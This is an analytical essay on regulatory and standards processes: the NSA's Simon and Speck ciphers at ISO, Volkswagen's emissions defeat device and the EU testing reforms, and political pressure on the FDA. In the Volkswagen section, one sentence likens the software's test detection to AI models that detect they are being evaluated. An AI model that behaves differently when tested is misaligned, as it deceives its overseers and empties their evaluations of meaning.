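In June 2013 the NSA published Simon and Speck, two families of block ciphers for devices with very little computing power, such as door locks and light bulbs. The US national body proposed adding them to an ISO standard in the autumn of 2014. According to the NSA's *SIMON and SPECK Information Paper*, the purpose was to let the Defense Department buy secure equipment on the ordinary market. Ashur and Luykx suggest that standardization had a further advantage, because World Trade Organization rules make it harder for a country to block a product over its cipher if that cipher is an international standard.

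The designers of a cipher usually publish a rationale that explains their choices, the attacks they tried and why they think the cipher resists them. Outsiders can then concentrate on what the designers may have missed. The NSA published no rationale with Simon and Speck. When delegates asked for one in 2015, an NSA designer said that providing it was not the designers' job. The agency released a document in June 2017, but most of its security analysis repeated work by outside researchers.

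Two of the NSA's designers were also the project's editors. An ISO editor collects comments, proposes answers and helps judge whether a draft is ready to advance. Inventors often do this job. The British delegate who reported on the 2016 meeting, for example, was editing the standard for his own protocol. The arrangement works well enough when delegates broadly agree, but in this case it let the sponsor answer its own critics. In 2016 the editors dismissed security concerns by replying that ISO had already decided to go ahead.

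Even that decision was in dispute. It rested on a show of support by countries in Jaipur in 2015, although the rules required the experts at the meeting to vote as individuals. Delegates suggested repeating the vote in Tampa six months later, but the NSA objected that too few experts were present.

| Date | Question | Who voted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Start a working draft? | Countries | 3 for, 2 against, all others abstaining |
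| April 2016 | Move on to formal ballots? | Experts | 8 for, 16 against, 8 abstaining |
| December 2016 to February 2017 | Approve the first committee draft? | National bodies | 15 for, 8 against, 26 abstaining |
| Second half of 2017 | Approve the second committee draft? | National bodies | 15 for, 7 against |
| December 2017 to February 2018 | Approve the third committee draft? | National bodies | 14 for, 8 against |
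| April 2018 | Cancel the project? | 16 countries | 8 for, 4 for another ballot instead, 4 abstaining |

The three ballots on committee drafts gave the ciphers 65%, 68% and 64% of the votes. Only the second reached two-thirds.

### The argument over the security margin

Simon and Speck, like DES, scramble each block in a series of rounds. Researchers usually attack a shortened version first, and the security margin is the share of rounds that their best attack cannot reach. The NSA said in 2017 that the margins averaged about 30% and were all above 25%.

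Some delegates calculated the margin themselves from figures in the agency's own document. One version of Simon, with 96-bit blocks and a 96-bit key, has 52 rounds. According to the designers, the simplest statistical patterns an attacker could use stopped being useful at 29 rounds. They wrote that combining many such patterns might, "very conservatively", extend this by half, to 43.5 rounds. An attacker can also normally add a round at each end, for a total of 45.5. That leaves 6.5 of the 52 rounds, a margin of 12.5%. The delegates found no margin above 18.2% for Speck.

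The designers answered that readers had mistaken an upper limit for an estimate, and they changed the extension from half to a quarter. This gives the same version of Simon a margin of about 26%, just above the promised minimum. The dispute therefore depended largely on the size of the extension. The NSA said that published research and its own internal analysis supported the lower value, but it did not release the internal analysis.

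Nobody had broken a full version of Simon or Speck, despite their small security margins. The delegates had a firmer objection to the small block sizes. With 48-bit blocks, a user should not encrypt more than 2²⁴ blocks, or about 100 megabytes, with one key. The NSA withdrew the 48-bit versions in October 2016 and everything below 128 bits in April 2017. These concessions made the proposal safer but harder to justify, since the smallest versions had been the most attractive for tiny devices. ISO already had other lightweight ciphers, and AES was good enough for most purposes.

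### Distrust and the decision to cancel

Delegates in Berlin asked the editors in October 2017 whether the NSA had known in 2013 about all the attacks that academics later published, and whether it knew of any others. The editors refused to answer. Although the latest draft had just won more than two-thirds support, the group decided that sustained opposition remained and sent out a third draft. That draft received less support, and in April 2018 the delegates in Wuhan voted to cancel the project.

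Their official explanation was that the ciphers' security was not well enough understood and that the designers had refused to provide more information. They added that the decision was not a judgement on the ciphers' security or quality. The NSA's information paper quotes this disclaimer, cites more than 70 studies in support of the ciphers, and states that the agency knows of no technique that would let it or anyone else exploit them. That last statement comes close to answering the second question from Berlin, though outsiders cannot check it.

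According to the paper, the proposal fell short of an "effective 75%", whereas the group mentioned a two-thirds requirement in its explanation. The two figures may refer to different stages, because a draft international standard also fails if more than a quarter of the votes are against it. The ciphers would have failed that test on all three ballots.

Many people thought distrust of the NSA had decided the matter. *ISO Rejects NSA Encryption Algorithms* (Schneier, 2017) gave this explanation seven months before the final vote, quoting a Reuters report that more than a dozen of the experts involved feared a back door. The Israeli delegate Orr Dunkelman told Reuters, "I don't trust the designers." Reuters attributed the suspicions largely to the documents Snowden had leaked. Delegates also brought up Dual EC, which ISO had adopted at the request of the United States. NSA delegates asked the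 others to judge the ciphers on technical merit, wherever they came from. Some experts demanded proof that there was no back door, and the NSA correctly replied that nobody can prove this for a block cipher.

The critics had no evidence of a planted weakness, probably because there wasn't one. Simon and Speck use a few simple operations, which leave much less room to hide one than Dual EC's unexplained constants did. A more realistic worry was that the NSA knew a method of attack that academics had not yet discovered, as it had with DES. A full design rationale could not have ruled this out, but it would have given other cryptographers something to test. Distrust seems to have decided the outcome, and the NSA's refusal to answer questions made that distrust reasonable.

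### Why one proposal passed and the other failed

The delegates who dealt with Simon and Speck were mostly specialists, and they had three and a half years to return to their objections in the same small working group. That time helped the sceptics. When the NSA argued in 2015 that academic analysis was no longer producing surprises, new attacks on Speck appeared before the next meeting. OOXML went through a fast track, which favoured its sponsor. It was sent to 87 national bodies, many of which had never worked on document formats, and they had a month to decide after the Geneva meeting.

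Once OOXML had enough votes, continued opposition had no effect. Simon and Speck also had enough votes in 2017, but the working group still asked whether the dissenters' technical questions had an answer. Counting votes alone is quicker and harder for a stubborn minority to exploit, but it rewards whoever can win over the largest number of uninformed members.

Rival interests probably mattered less than they seem to. China, Japan, Russia and South Korea have a reason to obstruct an American cipher because they have their own to promote. Yet Russia supported Simon and Speck in the study period, while Norway and Germany opposed them. Microsoft also had powerful rivals, but they could not stop it. It had a large network of business partners in many countries who could join a committee for a modest fee. The NSA had no comparable allies, and its history made even friendly governments' experts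 suspicious.

Eight negative votes were enough to keep the ciphers Simon and Speck below two-thirds approval in the last ballot. That outcome was defensible, but a group of governments that wanted to protect their own manufacturers could block a sound standard in the same way, as long as their delegates kept finding technical questions to ask.

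## Vehicle emissions tests before and after the Volkswagen scandal, 2007 to 2026

In 2007 the European Union adopted a law that limited nitrogen oxides from new diesel cars to 180 milligrams per kilometre, and to 80 from 2014. New models met both limits in the laboratory, but emissions on the road had hardly changed in 15 years, according to *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (Gieseke and Gerbrandy, 2017), which sets out the findings of a European Parliament committee. Because the test was easy, carmakers could comply on paper without having to win a vote on the limit, unlike Microsoft and the NSA, which had to win votes at ISO.

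Nitrogen oxides form when fuel burns at high temperatures. One of them, nitrogen dioxide, harms the lungs, and high levels of it contributed to about 72,000 premature deaths in Europe in 2012. Diesel engines emit far more nitrogen oxides than petrol engines but less carbon dioxide, so governments had encouraged drivers to buy diesels to limit climate change.

### A predictable test and a choice of examiner

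A laboratory measures a car's exhaust while the car runs on rollers through a test cycle, a fixed pattern of speeds. Europe's cycle, last updated in 1997, began with a cold engine at 20 to 30 °C. The car drove a gentle urban pattern four times and then a faster stretch, taking about 20 minutes in all. Because the conditions were fixed, any laboratory could repeat the test, but manufacturers could also tune their engines for it.

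Manufacturers had a reason to turn down exhaust-cleaning systems outside the test, since doing so saved money and spared customers inconvenience. An engine can recirculate part of its exhaust, but this may clog components in cold weather. It can also store the nitrogen oxides in a trap, which takes extra fuel to clean, or neutralise them with urea, which the driver has to refill.

In type approval, a national authority certifies that a sample of a model meets the rules. It appoints testing organisations, called technical services, to do or supervise the tests. An approval from any of the then 28 EU member states was valid in all of them, so carmakers could choose which authority to use. Language, speed and fees influenced their choice, but so did an authority's willingness to interpret the rules flexibly.

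The carmaker usually also chose the technical service and paid it. Many tests took place in the carmaker's own laboratory while the technical service watched. Some services also sold carmakers advice on how to pass, and manufacturers partly owned others. According to evidence from UTAC, a French technical service, running extra tests without being asked would have cost money and might have endangered relations with customers. Authorities almost never refused an approval, because a carmaker that expected a refusal would withdraw its application. No effective system stopped it from then trying another country.

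The European Commission, the EU's executive, told the inquiry that it had no concrete evidence of conflicts of interest and that manufacturers in many industries pay for their own approvals. Carmakers in the United States also pay fees, but the money goes to the Treasury, and Congress separately funds the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which certifies the cars. The more important difference is probably that a carmaker unhappy with the EPA cannot seek certification from another federal agency.

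### Three diesel cars in California

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, wanted to persuade European legislators that diesels could be clean. According to a timeline by CAFEE (2019), an engine research centre at West Virginia University, the ICCT looked for proof on American roads because the US emissions limit, about 44 mg/km, was already much lower than Europe's. CAFEE won the testing contract, which was worth about $69,000 according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

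For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues drove three diesel cars along five routes in California, on motorways, in cities and up a mountain, while portable instruments in each car analysed the exhaust. The study identified the cars only by letter, but A and B were Volkswagens and C was a BMW.

| Car | System for nitrogen oxides | On the road, compared with the US limit | In the laboratory |
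|---|---|---|---|
| A | Trap | 15 to 35 times the limit | 22 mg/km |
| B | Urea | 5 to 20 times | 16 mg/km |
| C | Urea | At or below the limit, but about 10 times in the mountains | Not tested |

California's regulator ran the laboratory tests, and both Volkswagens passed easily. The engineers had checked all three cars for faults and found none. They had also started the road tests with warm engines, which should have made the road results look better, because the laboratory cycle included a cold start, when exhaust systems work less well.

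Car B then travelled nearly 4,000 km from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, and its emissions averaged six times the limit. On flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h they stayed below the limit, so the car's equipment could clean the exhaust. The BMW's results made it hard to blame the instruments or Californian traffic. Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three cars and did not accuse anyone of cheating.

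### How the software recognised a test

A defeat device is equipment or software that makes emissions controls work better in a test than on the road. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company's engineers began designing a diesel for the American market in 2006 and concluded that they could not meet the new emissions limit with a car that enough people would buy. Their defeat device was software that compared the car's movement with the published test cycles. If the two matched, the car cleaned its exhaust fully. Otherwise it turned the controls down and emitted up to 40 times the legal amount.

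Around 2012 parts of the exhaust system began to fail, and engineers suspected this was because the cars were spending too much time in test mode. Volkswagen kept the software and improved it in 2014. Cars now started in road mode and switched to test mode only when the software detected a test. It also checked the angle of the steering wheel, because a car being tested on rollers does not need to be steered. The company installed the new version in cars already on the road and told customers that it would improve durability and emissions. People who evaluate AI models face a related problem when a model detects that it is being tested.

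The EPA and the California Air Resources Board spent more than 18 months looking for the cause of the road test results. Volkswagen gave them data and presentations that pointed to innocent technical faults. The regulators tested cars themselves, asked increasingly specific questions, and finally said they would not certify the company's 2016 diesels without an adequate explanation. On 3 September 2015, Volkswagen's engineers admitted to the California board that they had used a defeat device.

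The EPA announced the violation on 18 September. It initially covered about 482,000 cars, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three crimes and pay $4.3 billion in penalties, on top of earlier settlements worth over $15 billion.

The regulators began asking questions because of the road tests, but they got an answer because they could refuse to issue a certificate. Experts told the Parliament's inquiry that searching a car's software for a hidden function takes too long to be a routine check. American regulators could instead require the manufacturer to explain when and why its emissions controls changed. European carmakers did not have to disclose this for passenger cars until April 2016.

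### What European officials had known

The Parliament's inquiry distinguished between knowing that diesels polluted more on the road than in tests and knowing that someone was cheating. The Commission and national authorities had known about the gap between road and test emissions since at least 2004 or 2005, when the Commission was drafting the 2007 law. Legislators kept the old test to avoid delaying limits on soot, but they required cars to comply "in normal use" and told the Commission to revise the test if it no longer reflected real driving.

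The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, began testing cars on the road in 2007. It found average emissions of two to four times the limit, and up to 14 times the limit over some stretches. In November 2010 it told governments and industry that portable instruments were accurate enough to base regulation on, and it published its results a few months later.

On 30 April 2012 the centre emailed the Commission's industry department about a diesel car that met its emissions limit only between 20 and 30 °C, the range used in the official test. The car also seemed to store its starting temperature for at least 20 minutes. An official replied that this was "a clear case of 'hard' cycle beating". The exchange led to no action, and the department's senior officials later said that nobody had told them about it. In 2013 the centre published a report that discussed the possible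 use of defeat devices.

The inquiry found that no European authority had detected Volkswagen's software before September 2015. Most experts attributed the gap between laboratory and road emissions to a poor test and to cars tuned to pass it. But no member state had used any other test for type approval, although the law allowed it, and the Commission had never used its power to ask how cars controlled emissions in the cold. The Commission argued that looking for defeat devices was the member states' job. The inquiry agreed but said the Commission should have made sure they did it. It also rejected the excuse that there had been no evidence, "as evidence cannot be found unless it is sought".

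The documents support the main charge, although Parliament was not a neutral judge, since it had agreed in 2007 to keep the old test. The Commission publicly defended itself, as Agence Europe's *Commission defends itself after provisional report from European Parliament committee of inquiry* reported. The Joint Research Centre published correct findings for years, but no official had to respond to them. It was still in a better position than the National Bureau of Standards had been in 1953, because nobody impounded its reports.

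### Negotiating the on-road test

In January 2011 the European Commission set up a working group to design a test of emissions in real driving. The group planned to choose a method by February 2012 and have it ready when the 80 mg/km limit took effect in 2014. It did not choose portable instruments until February 2013, and the compliance date slipped to 2017.

Carmakers and some governments said that a fair, repeatable road test was difficult to design and that early portable instruments had been unreliable. Former commissioners also cited slow EU decision-making and a wish to spare industry after the 2008 financial crisis. The inquiry thought these explanations insufficient. More than half of the group's participants came from the car industry, and most governments sent nobody. The industry participants kept reopening settled questions, and the Commission had few engineers of its own to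 argue with the industry's. NIST had a similar shortage of in-house experts when it dealt with the NSA.

The limit for the new test was the legal limit of 80 mg/km multiplied by the conformity factor, so a factor of 2.1 gives 168 mg/km and a factor of 1.5 gives 120. On 28 October 2015, less than six weeks after the EPA's announcement, government representatives met in the EU's technical committee on motor vehicles to set the factor. The European Commission's *Final minutes of the 51st meeting of the Technical Committee* (2015) list what each representative wanted. The table shows a selection, with the resulting limits in mg/km.

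| | First step | Limit | Second step | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1.4 | 112 | 1.18 | 94 |
| Commission's proposal | 1.6 | 128 | 1.2 | 96 |
| Spain | 2.3 | 184 | 1.6 | 128 |
| Sweden | 2.5 | 200 | 1.2 | 96 |
| Italy | 2.5 | 200 | 1.4 | 112 |
| Czech Republic | 2.7 | 216 | 1.7 | 136 |
| Romania | 2.8 | 224 | 1.8 | 144 |
| **Adopted** | 2.1 | 168 | 1.5 | 120 |

The Netherlands wanted to go straight to the final factor in 2017. Germany asked for a higher factor than the Commission's without naming a figure. The inquiry later found that some governments had taken one position in public and another in the committee.

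The chairman first offered a factor of 2.1 followed by 1.5, which most governments found too strict. The Commission then described the second step as a factor of 1.0 plus a "measurement tolerance" of 0.5, to be reviewed every year. Cars could still emit 120 mg/km, but the Commission now attributed the extra 40 mg/km to the instruments. It also promised to keep manufacturers' emissions strategies confidential, and the committee approved the package.

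### The argument about instrument error

Portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory ones because they have to fit in a car and work while it moves. The Commission estimated that they added about 19 percent to the uncertainty on average and about 30 percent at most, and that the average could soon fall to between 10 and 15 percent.

If an instrument reads 30 percent too high, a car that emits exactly 80 mg/km will appear to emit 104. A factor of 1.3 would protect that car from failing unfairly, and the Commission's original 1.2 would cover the average error. A factor of 1.5 is well above both. It allows a car that emits 120 mg/km to pass if the instrument is accurate, and a car that emits 170 to pass if the instrument reads 30 percent too low.

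The inquiry concluded that conformity factors had no technical justification. Its own evidence does not fully support this, because several experts, including the EPA's, had said that regulators needed some allowance for error. But the allowance does not have to favour the carmaker. Regulators could hold every car to a reading of 80, for example, and leave manufacturers to design for 60 so that measurement error would rarely make a car fail. Governments can choose who bears the risk of error, but the size of the error is a technical finding, and they agreed on a tolerance much larger than the error their experts had reported.

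The first factor, 2.1, was instead meant to give companies time to redesign their cars. Some transition was reasonable, but carmakers had known the limit since 2007. Most experts who spoke to the inquiry thought 2.1 was unnecessarily high because many cars already in production could manage about 1.5. If governments believed industry needed longer, they could have proposed a law to postpone the 80 mg/km limit and defended it in public. The conformity factor gave carmakers most of the same relief while the official limit stayed at 80 mg/km.

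### A failed veto and three cities in court

Parliament could block the measure only with the votes of more than half of all its members. In a debate on 18 January 2016, the industry commissioner, Elżbieta Bieńkowska, promised that each car's certificate would state its conformity factor and that a reform of type approval would follow (European Parliament, 2016). On 3 February the veto failed by 317 votes to 323.

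The cities of Paris, Brussels and Madrid then sued the Commission. The 2007 law let the Commission design tests, but Parliament and the member states had set the limit. In December 2018 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had no power to change that limit, according to the court's *Press Release No 198/18* (2018). The Commission had argued that its factors allowed for technical and statistical uncertainty. The court replied, in a passage quoted by Planetizen (2018), that even if some adjustment was justified, one this large made it impossible to tell whether a car met the standard. It gave the Commission 12 months to amend the rule.

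Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed, arguing that the cities had no right to sue. A city can challenge an EU regulation of this kind only if it directly affects the city's legal position. The General Court had found that this one did, because it stopped cities from banning cars that had passed the new test. In January 2022 the Court of Justice disagreed and dismissed the case (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Press Release No 2/22*, 2022). According to Van Bael & Bellis, the law firm that represented Europe's carmakers, the judges held that cities could still restrict such cars for environmental reasons. Courthouse News reported that the court's adviser had sided with the cities in 2021.

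The higher court held that because the cities could keep the cars out, they could not challenge the rule that had let those cars onto the market. It never decided whether the Commission had exceeded its powers.

While the appeal was pending, the Commission asked Parliament and the member states to write the factors into law, which was the proper way to change a limit, but they could not agree. Governments supported a factor of 1.43, to which the Commission had already lowered the second step, and insisted that future changes remain a political decision, according to Agence Europe's *Dieselgate, Member States want to maintain control of conformity factor*. Parliament wanted to abolish conformity factors by September 2022. The Council of the European Union (2020) noted during the negotiations that Parliament thought carmakers should meet the limit without any allowance for instrument error.

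The 2022 judgment left the existing rule in force, and in 2023 the Commission reduced the factor to 1.1, which allows 88 mg/km. The annual reviews promised in 2015 eventually brought the tolerance close to the instruments' real error. In the meantime, carmakers legally sold diesels that emitted up to twice the official limit on the road.

### Independent checks on cars in use

The EU rewrote its type approval law in 2018, and the new version took effect in September 2020. National authorities must now test at least one car for every 40,000 new registrations, with a fifth of these tests covering emissions. The Commission can test cars itself, order a recall throughout the EU and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car. Previously only the country that had approved a car could effectively withdraw the approval. This mattered when Germany's authority alleged that some Fiat Chrysler cars contained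 a defeat device and the Italian authority that had approved them disagreed.

A separate measure, in force since January 2019, requires approval authorities to make annual emissions checks on cars already on the road. It also lets independent parties run officially recognised tests through accredited laboratories, according to the European Commission's *Clean Mobility*. A group like the ICCT could now produce a result that a European authority has to take seriously, which the West Virginia engineers could not have done in 2014.

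Courts have strengthened these checks. In July 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that software which weakened emissions controls below 15 °C was a defeat device, and that carmakers could not justify it as engine protection if it would be active for most of the year. That November the court allowed environmental groups to challenge type approvals, as Agence Europe's *Dieselgate, CJEU confirms that an approved environmental association is entitled to challenge* reported. The case concerned the German authority's approval of Volkswagen's repair for its cheating software. The ruling gave environmental groups the access to court that the three cities had lost ten months earlier.

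Carmakers still choose which country approves their cars and still pay for the tests. The reform makes a lenient authority less useful to them, because another country, the Commission or an outside laboratory can check the same car later. This is probably better protection than only cutting the financial link between carmakers and testers, as long as the Commission is willing to use its powers against large employers. Parliament recommended putting air quality and car emissions under one commissioner, but the Commission has kept them apart.

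### The United States turns to the limits

American regulators exposed Volkswagen's cheating by measuring its cars' emissions properly. From 2025, the Trump administration and Congress attacked the emissions limits and the legal authority to set them.

California was the first target. The Clean Air Act forbids states to set their own emissions standards for new vehicles, except California, which began regulating cars before the federal government did. The EPA must waive the ban for California unless it finds a specific legal reason not to, and other states may then copy the standards. Because California has this separate authority, it also has its own expert regulator and the laboratory that tested the two Volkswagens.

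In December 2024 the EPA granted California a waiver for a rule that would end the sale of new petrol and diesel cars, other than some plug-in hybrids, by 2035. Congress cancelled this waiver, and two others that covered lorries, under the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority overturn recent agency rules. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, and the Senate parliamentarian had both concluded that the Act did not apply because waivers were not rules. President Trump signed the resolutions on 12 June 2025. California and ten other states sued the same day, arguing that Congress had misused the procedure.

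Eight days later the Supreme Court ruled, in a separate case, that fuel producers could challenge an earlier waiver because cleaner cars would reduce their sales. The American court thus accepted a company's financial loss as grounds to sue, while the European court had dismissed a challenge by three cities worried about their air quality.

The second target was the endangerment finding of 2009, in which the EPA determined that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. The Clean Air Act requires such a finding before the agency can limit these gases from vehicles. In July 2025 the EPA proposed to repeal the finding, partly on scientific grounds, and cited a report by five researchers the Energy Secretary had chosen. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine responded in September that the finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had grown stronger.

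For the final repeal, in February 2026, the EPA instead made the legal argument that Congress had never authorised it to regulate vehicles because of global climate change. The repeal abolished all federal greenhouse gas limits for vehicles. States and health and environmental groups challenged it in the federal appeals court in Washington. Dropping the scientific argument made the repeal more honest, whatever the merits of the legal one, because a government can decide that it lacks the power to limit a gas, or does not want to, without disputing the gas's effects.

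The repeal also ended manufacturers' duty to measure and report greenhouse gases under the abolished rules. Fuel economy tests still give a good estimate of a car's carbon dioxide emissions, because these depend on how much fuel it burns. The limits on nitrogen oxides stayed in place.

In July 2025 the EPA announced that it would close its Office of Research and Development, which studied how pollution affects health, and move some of the work to a new office under the agency's head. It said its staff would fall to about 12,400, 23 percent fewer than in January. The EPA's vehicle laboratory in Michigan belongs to a different office, so the closure did not stop the agency from testing cars. But regulators rely on health research to decide how low a limit should be, and cutting scientists' jobs can weaken that research without leaving an altered report for outsiders to find.

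## The FDA from emergency contraception to vaccine guidance, 2003 to 2026

In autumn 2020 the White House delayed FDA guidance on how long vaccine makers should watch trial participants for side effects. The FDA published the same advice in the background papers for a public meeting, and the White House cleared the guidance that day. The agency had done much worse in a dispute over an emergency contraceptive between 2003 and 2013. Publishing its advice in this way has been less useful since 2025, when much of the pressure began to come from the FDA's own leaders.

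### How the FDA writes and clears guidance

Guidance usually starts in the FDA centre that reviews the product, such as the drug centre or the biologics centre, which handles vaccines and blood products. For important guidance, the agency publishes a draft, takes public comments, and then issues a final version. It can skip the comments when waiting for them is not feasible or appropriate, as it did for the vaccine guidance of October 2020.

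Important guidance also goes through clearance before publication. The commissioner's office and the agency's lawyers read the text, and then the Department of Health and Human Services does. An October 2019 executive order required agencies to send significant guidance to the White House Office of Management and Budget as well, which could ask for changes or delay it.

FDA guidance does not bind companies, but they follow it because the agency will also judge their applications. A late-stage vaccine trial can involve tens of thousands of people. A company that tracks participants for less time than the FDA recommends may finish the trial and then learn that the reviewers want more data. Most companies would rather know the FDA's view before they start, even if the guidance is only a draft.

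### Advisory committees and emergency use

The FDA also consults committees of outside experts. Its vaccine committee reviews data on safety and effectiveness, and the agency usually follows the committee's advice but does not have to, according to the NITAG Resource Center. The FDA discloses little about its reviews, partly to protect trade secrets, but it posts online the papers it gives to these committees, according to the legal blog Written Description (2020).

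An emergency use authorisation lets doctors use a product that the FDA has not approved. Once the health secretary has declared an emergency, the agency can issue one if it is reasonable to believe that the product may be effective, its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks, and there is no adequate approved alternative. Normal approval requires much stronger evidence. The "may be effective" standard leaves a lot to judgement, so an official who wants a product released quickly has room to argue for it.

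### Plan B under two administrations

In April 2003 a small company asked the FDA to let it sell Plan B, an emergency contraceptive pill, without a prescription. Two advisory committees met jointly that December and voted 23 to 4 in favour, and the FDA's reviewers agreed. In May 2004 the acting director of the drug centre refused the application, citing concerns about girls under 16 using the pill without medical supervision.

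The Government Accountability Office's *Food and Drug Administration* (2005) found four unusual things about the refusal. The officials who would normally have signed it disagreed with it and did not sign. Senior managers were more involved than in similar cases, and reviewers said they had heard early on that management would decide. Officials gave conflicting accounts of whether the decision came before the reviews were finished. The acting director also relied on an argument that he acknowledged had no precedent in a decision of this kind. He argued that younger teenagers, being less mature, might take more sexual risks if they could buy the pill without a prescription, and that data on older teenagers could not settle the question. The FDA had previously accepted such data.

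Between 1994 and 2004 the joint committees considered 23 applications to drop a prescription requirement. The Plan B application was the only one the FDA refused after a favourable vote. The FDA replied to GAO that senior managers naturally get involved in controversial decisions, but its examples all concerned prescription drugs. GAO did not examine contacts between the FDA and the rest of the government, so it could not establish whether anyone outside the FDA had asked for the refusal.

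Ruling on a lawsuit in 2009, Judge Edward Korman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York found that the FDA commissioner had acted "at the behest of political actors". By then the FDA allowed women 18 and over to buy emergency contraception without a prescription. Korman extended this to 17-year-olds and told the agency to reconsider the remaining restrictions without political interference. He left that decision to the FDA partly because a new President had nominated new leaders for the agency.

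The FDA's leaders agreed in 2011 to approve a one-pill version of Plan B, an emergency contraceptive, for all ages. On 7 December the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, ordered them to refuse. She said that the manufacturer's studies did not cover all the ages at which girls could buy the pill, and that about 10 percent of girls can become pregnant by the age of 11. President Obama supported her. In *Statement from FDA Commissioner Margaret Hamburg, M.D. on Plan B One-Step* (Hamburg, 2011), published the same day, the commissioner said that she and the drug centre had found adequate evidence of safety and effectiveness for all ages, and that the Secretary had overruled them. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, Hamburg later acknowledged that Congress had given the Secretary the authority to decide.

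Sebelius acted more openly than the officials of 2004. She put her name to the decision and gave a reason that the public could compare with the FDA's own conclusion. But the reason she gave was insufficient data, and Judge Korman did not believe her. His 2013 judgment in *Tummino v. Hamburg* pointed out that very few 11-year-olds would use the pill and that the youngest girls could already get it with a prescription. The FDA also let shops sell drugs that it considered unsafe for children, with only a warning on the label. Korman called Sebelius's decision "politically motivated", according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge lifts age restrictions on over-the-counter sales of morning-after pill*.

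The FDA approved the one-pill version for all ages on 20 June 2013, and the government dropped its appeal a month later, according to the Center for Reproductive Rights' *Tummino v. Hamburg*. The approval came nine and a half years after the committees voted. Their vote did not prevent the refusal, but it helped persuade the court that the FDA had departed from its normal practice.

### Hydroxychloroquine and plasma

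In March 2020 President Trump said that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, could be a "game changer" against Covid. He cited a French study of 36 patients. The FDA authorised emergency use that month and revoked the authorisation on 15 June, after studies suggested that the drug did not work and could have serious side effects.

The most detailed account of what followed is a 2022 report by the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a panel of the House of Representatives then led by Democrats. The report is openly hostile to Trump, but it quotes many emails and text messages and an interview with Stephen Hahn, then the FDA commissioner. Peter Navarro, a White House trade adviser, wanted the FDA to restore the authorisation. Steven Hatfill, a volunteer in his office, drafted a new request and passed it to a Michigan hospital group, which submitted it as its own. Hatfill told a doctor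 there never to mention the White House together with his name. The FDA refused the request in August.

The agency resisted pressure less well over convalescent plasma, the antibody-containing part of blood from people who have recovered. It had failed to persuade academics to run randomised trials and had collected data from patients who were already getting plasma. Scientists at the National Institutes of Health thought this evidence insufficient, so the FDA delayed its decision while it gathered more. Trump reportedly wanted an authorisation by 21 August, just before the Republican convention. When the date passed, he accused the agency on Twitter of stalling until after the election. The FDA authorised plasma on 23 August, the day before the convention opened.

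At a press conference that day, Hahn said that plasma would have saved 35 out of 100 people sick with Covid. The 35 percent came from comparing some patients who received plasma rich in antibodies with similar patients who received weaker plasma. It was also a relative reduction in deaths, so if 10 in every 100 patients would otherwise have died, it would mean saving three or four of them.

Hahn apologised on Twitter the next day without clearing the text with the administration. The health department soon told the FDA to end its contract with the consultant who had advised him to apologise. FDA officials had supported the authorisation on scientific grounds, so it is hard to tell how much the pressure changed the decision itself. Its effect on the timing and on how officials described the data is much clearer.

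### The two-month rule

That summer the FDA decided to ask vaccine makers for a median of at least two months' follow-up after the last dose, meaning that half the participants in a late-stage trial would have been followed for at least that long. Hahn said the agency had based the period on published research and its own experience of when side effects appear. According to Pharmaceutical Executive, the agency also wanted safety data on more than 3,000 vaccinated people and at least five severe cases of Covid in the placebo group. The severe cases would help show whether the vaccine could make the disease worse.

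The FDA told companies informally about the two-month follow-up requirement and sent the formal guidance for clearance in September. By then it was clear that the requirement would probably rule out a vaccine before the election on 3 November. Someone who joined a trial on 1 September and had a second dose three weeks later would not reach two months of follow-up until 22 November.

On 21 September the text went to Paul Mango, a senior official at the health department, who FDA staff thought would "take a quick look and clear" it. But officials at the department and the White House questioned the 60 days in a series of meetings. Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, reportedly told Hahn on 23 September that the White House would not approve the guidance because it would delay a vaccine. That evening Trump told reporters that the guidance sounded like "a political move" and that the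 White House might not approve it.

Hahn refused to change the text. He argued that it should remain a scientific and clinical document, and that news of any changes would further reduce confidence in vaccines. "I totally supported the science and the clinical data behind it," he told the House panel, as Stars and Stripes (2022) reported.

The administration could have made a reasonable case for a shorter wait. Hundreds of Americans were dying of Covid every day, and delaying a vaccine could mean more deaths. The choice between 60 days and 45 could not be settled by calculation alone, because it depended partly on how much risk of an undiscovered side effect people would accept to get a vaccine sooner. Elected officials could properly have made that choice in public and taken responsibility for it. A senior official did tell the Associated Press that there was "no clinical or medical reason"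 for the two months, according to The Hospitalist. But the White House published neither an analysis nor a different period, and Trump had repeatedly linked the vaccine to the election. By holding back the document, the White House kept the FDA's advice from the public without openly making a decision of its own.

Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's biologics centre, told Hahn on 29 September that the uncertainty was causing more problems than a decision either way would. The same day he sent a colleague a draft appendix for the vaccine committee's next meeting. The appendix used the same words as the blocked guidance to summarise the advice the FDA had already given companies, including the median of two months.

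The agency posted the papers on 6 October, the day after the *New York Times* reported the block. Hahn told the White House they were coming but did not ask for permission. Later that day Meadows called to say the formal guidance was approved. Trump called it "another political hit job" on Twitter.

### Why publication worked

The White House controlled the clearance of guidance, but the FDA could lawfully publish the same wording in the background papers it routinely prepared for its advisory committees. According to RAPS, the vaccine committee's 22 October meeting had been scheduled since August, so the agency already had a reason to publish such papers. To stop them, the White House would have had to interfere with a public meeting two weeks before it took place.

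The companies also made the block less useful. They already knew the criteria, as BioPharma Dive noted, and had been planning their trials accordingly. In September, nine of them had publicly promised to seek authorisation only after a late-stage trial showed safety and efficacy. They did not promise two months of follow-up, but the pledge would have made an early application embarrassing, and manufacturers had their own reasons to avoid selling a vaccine that people distrusted.

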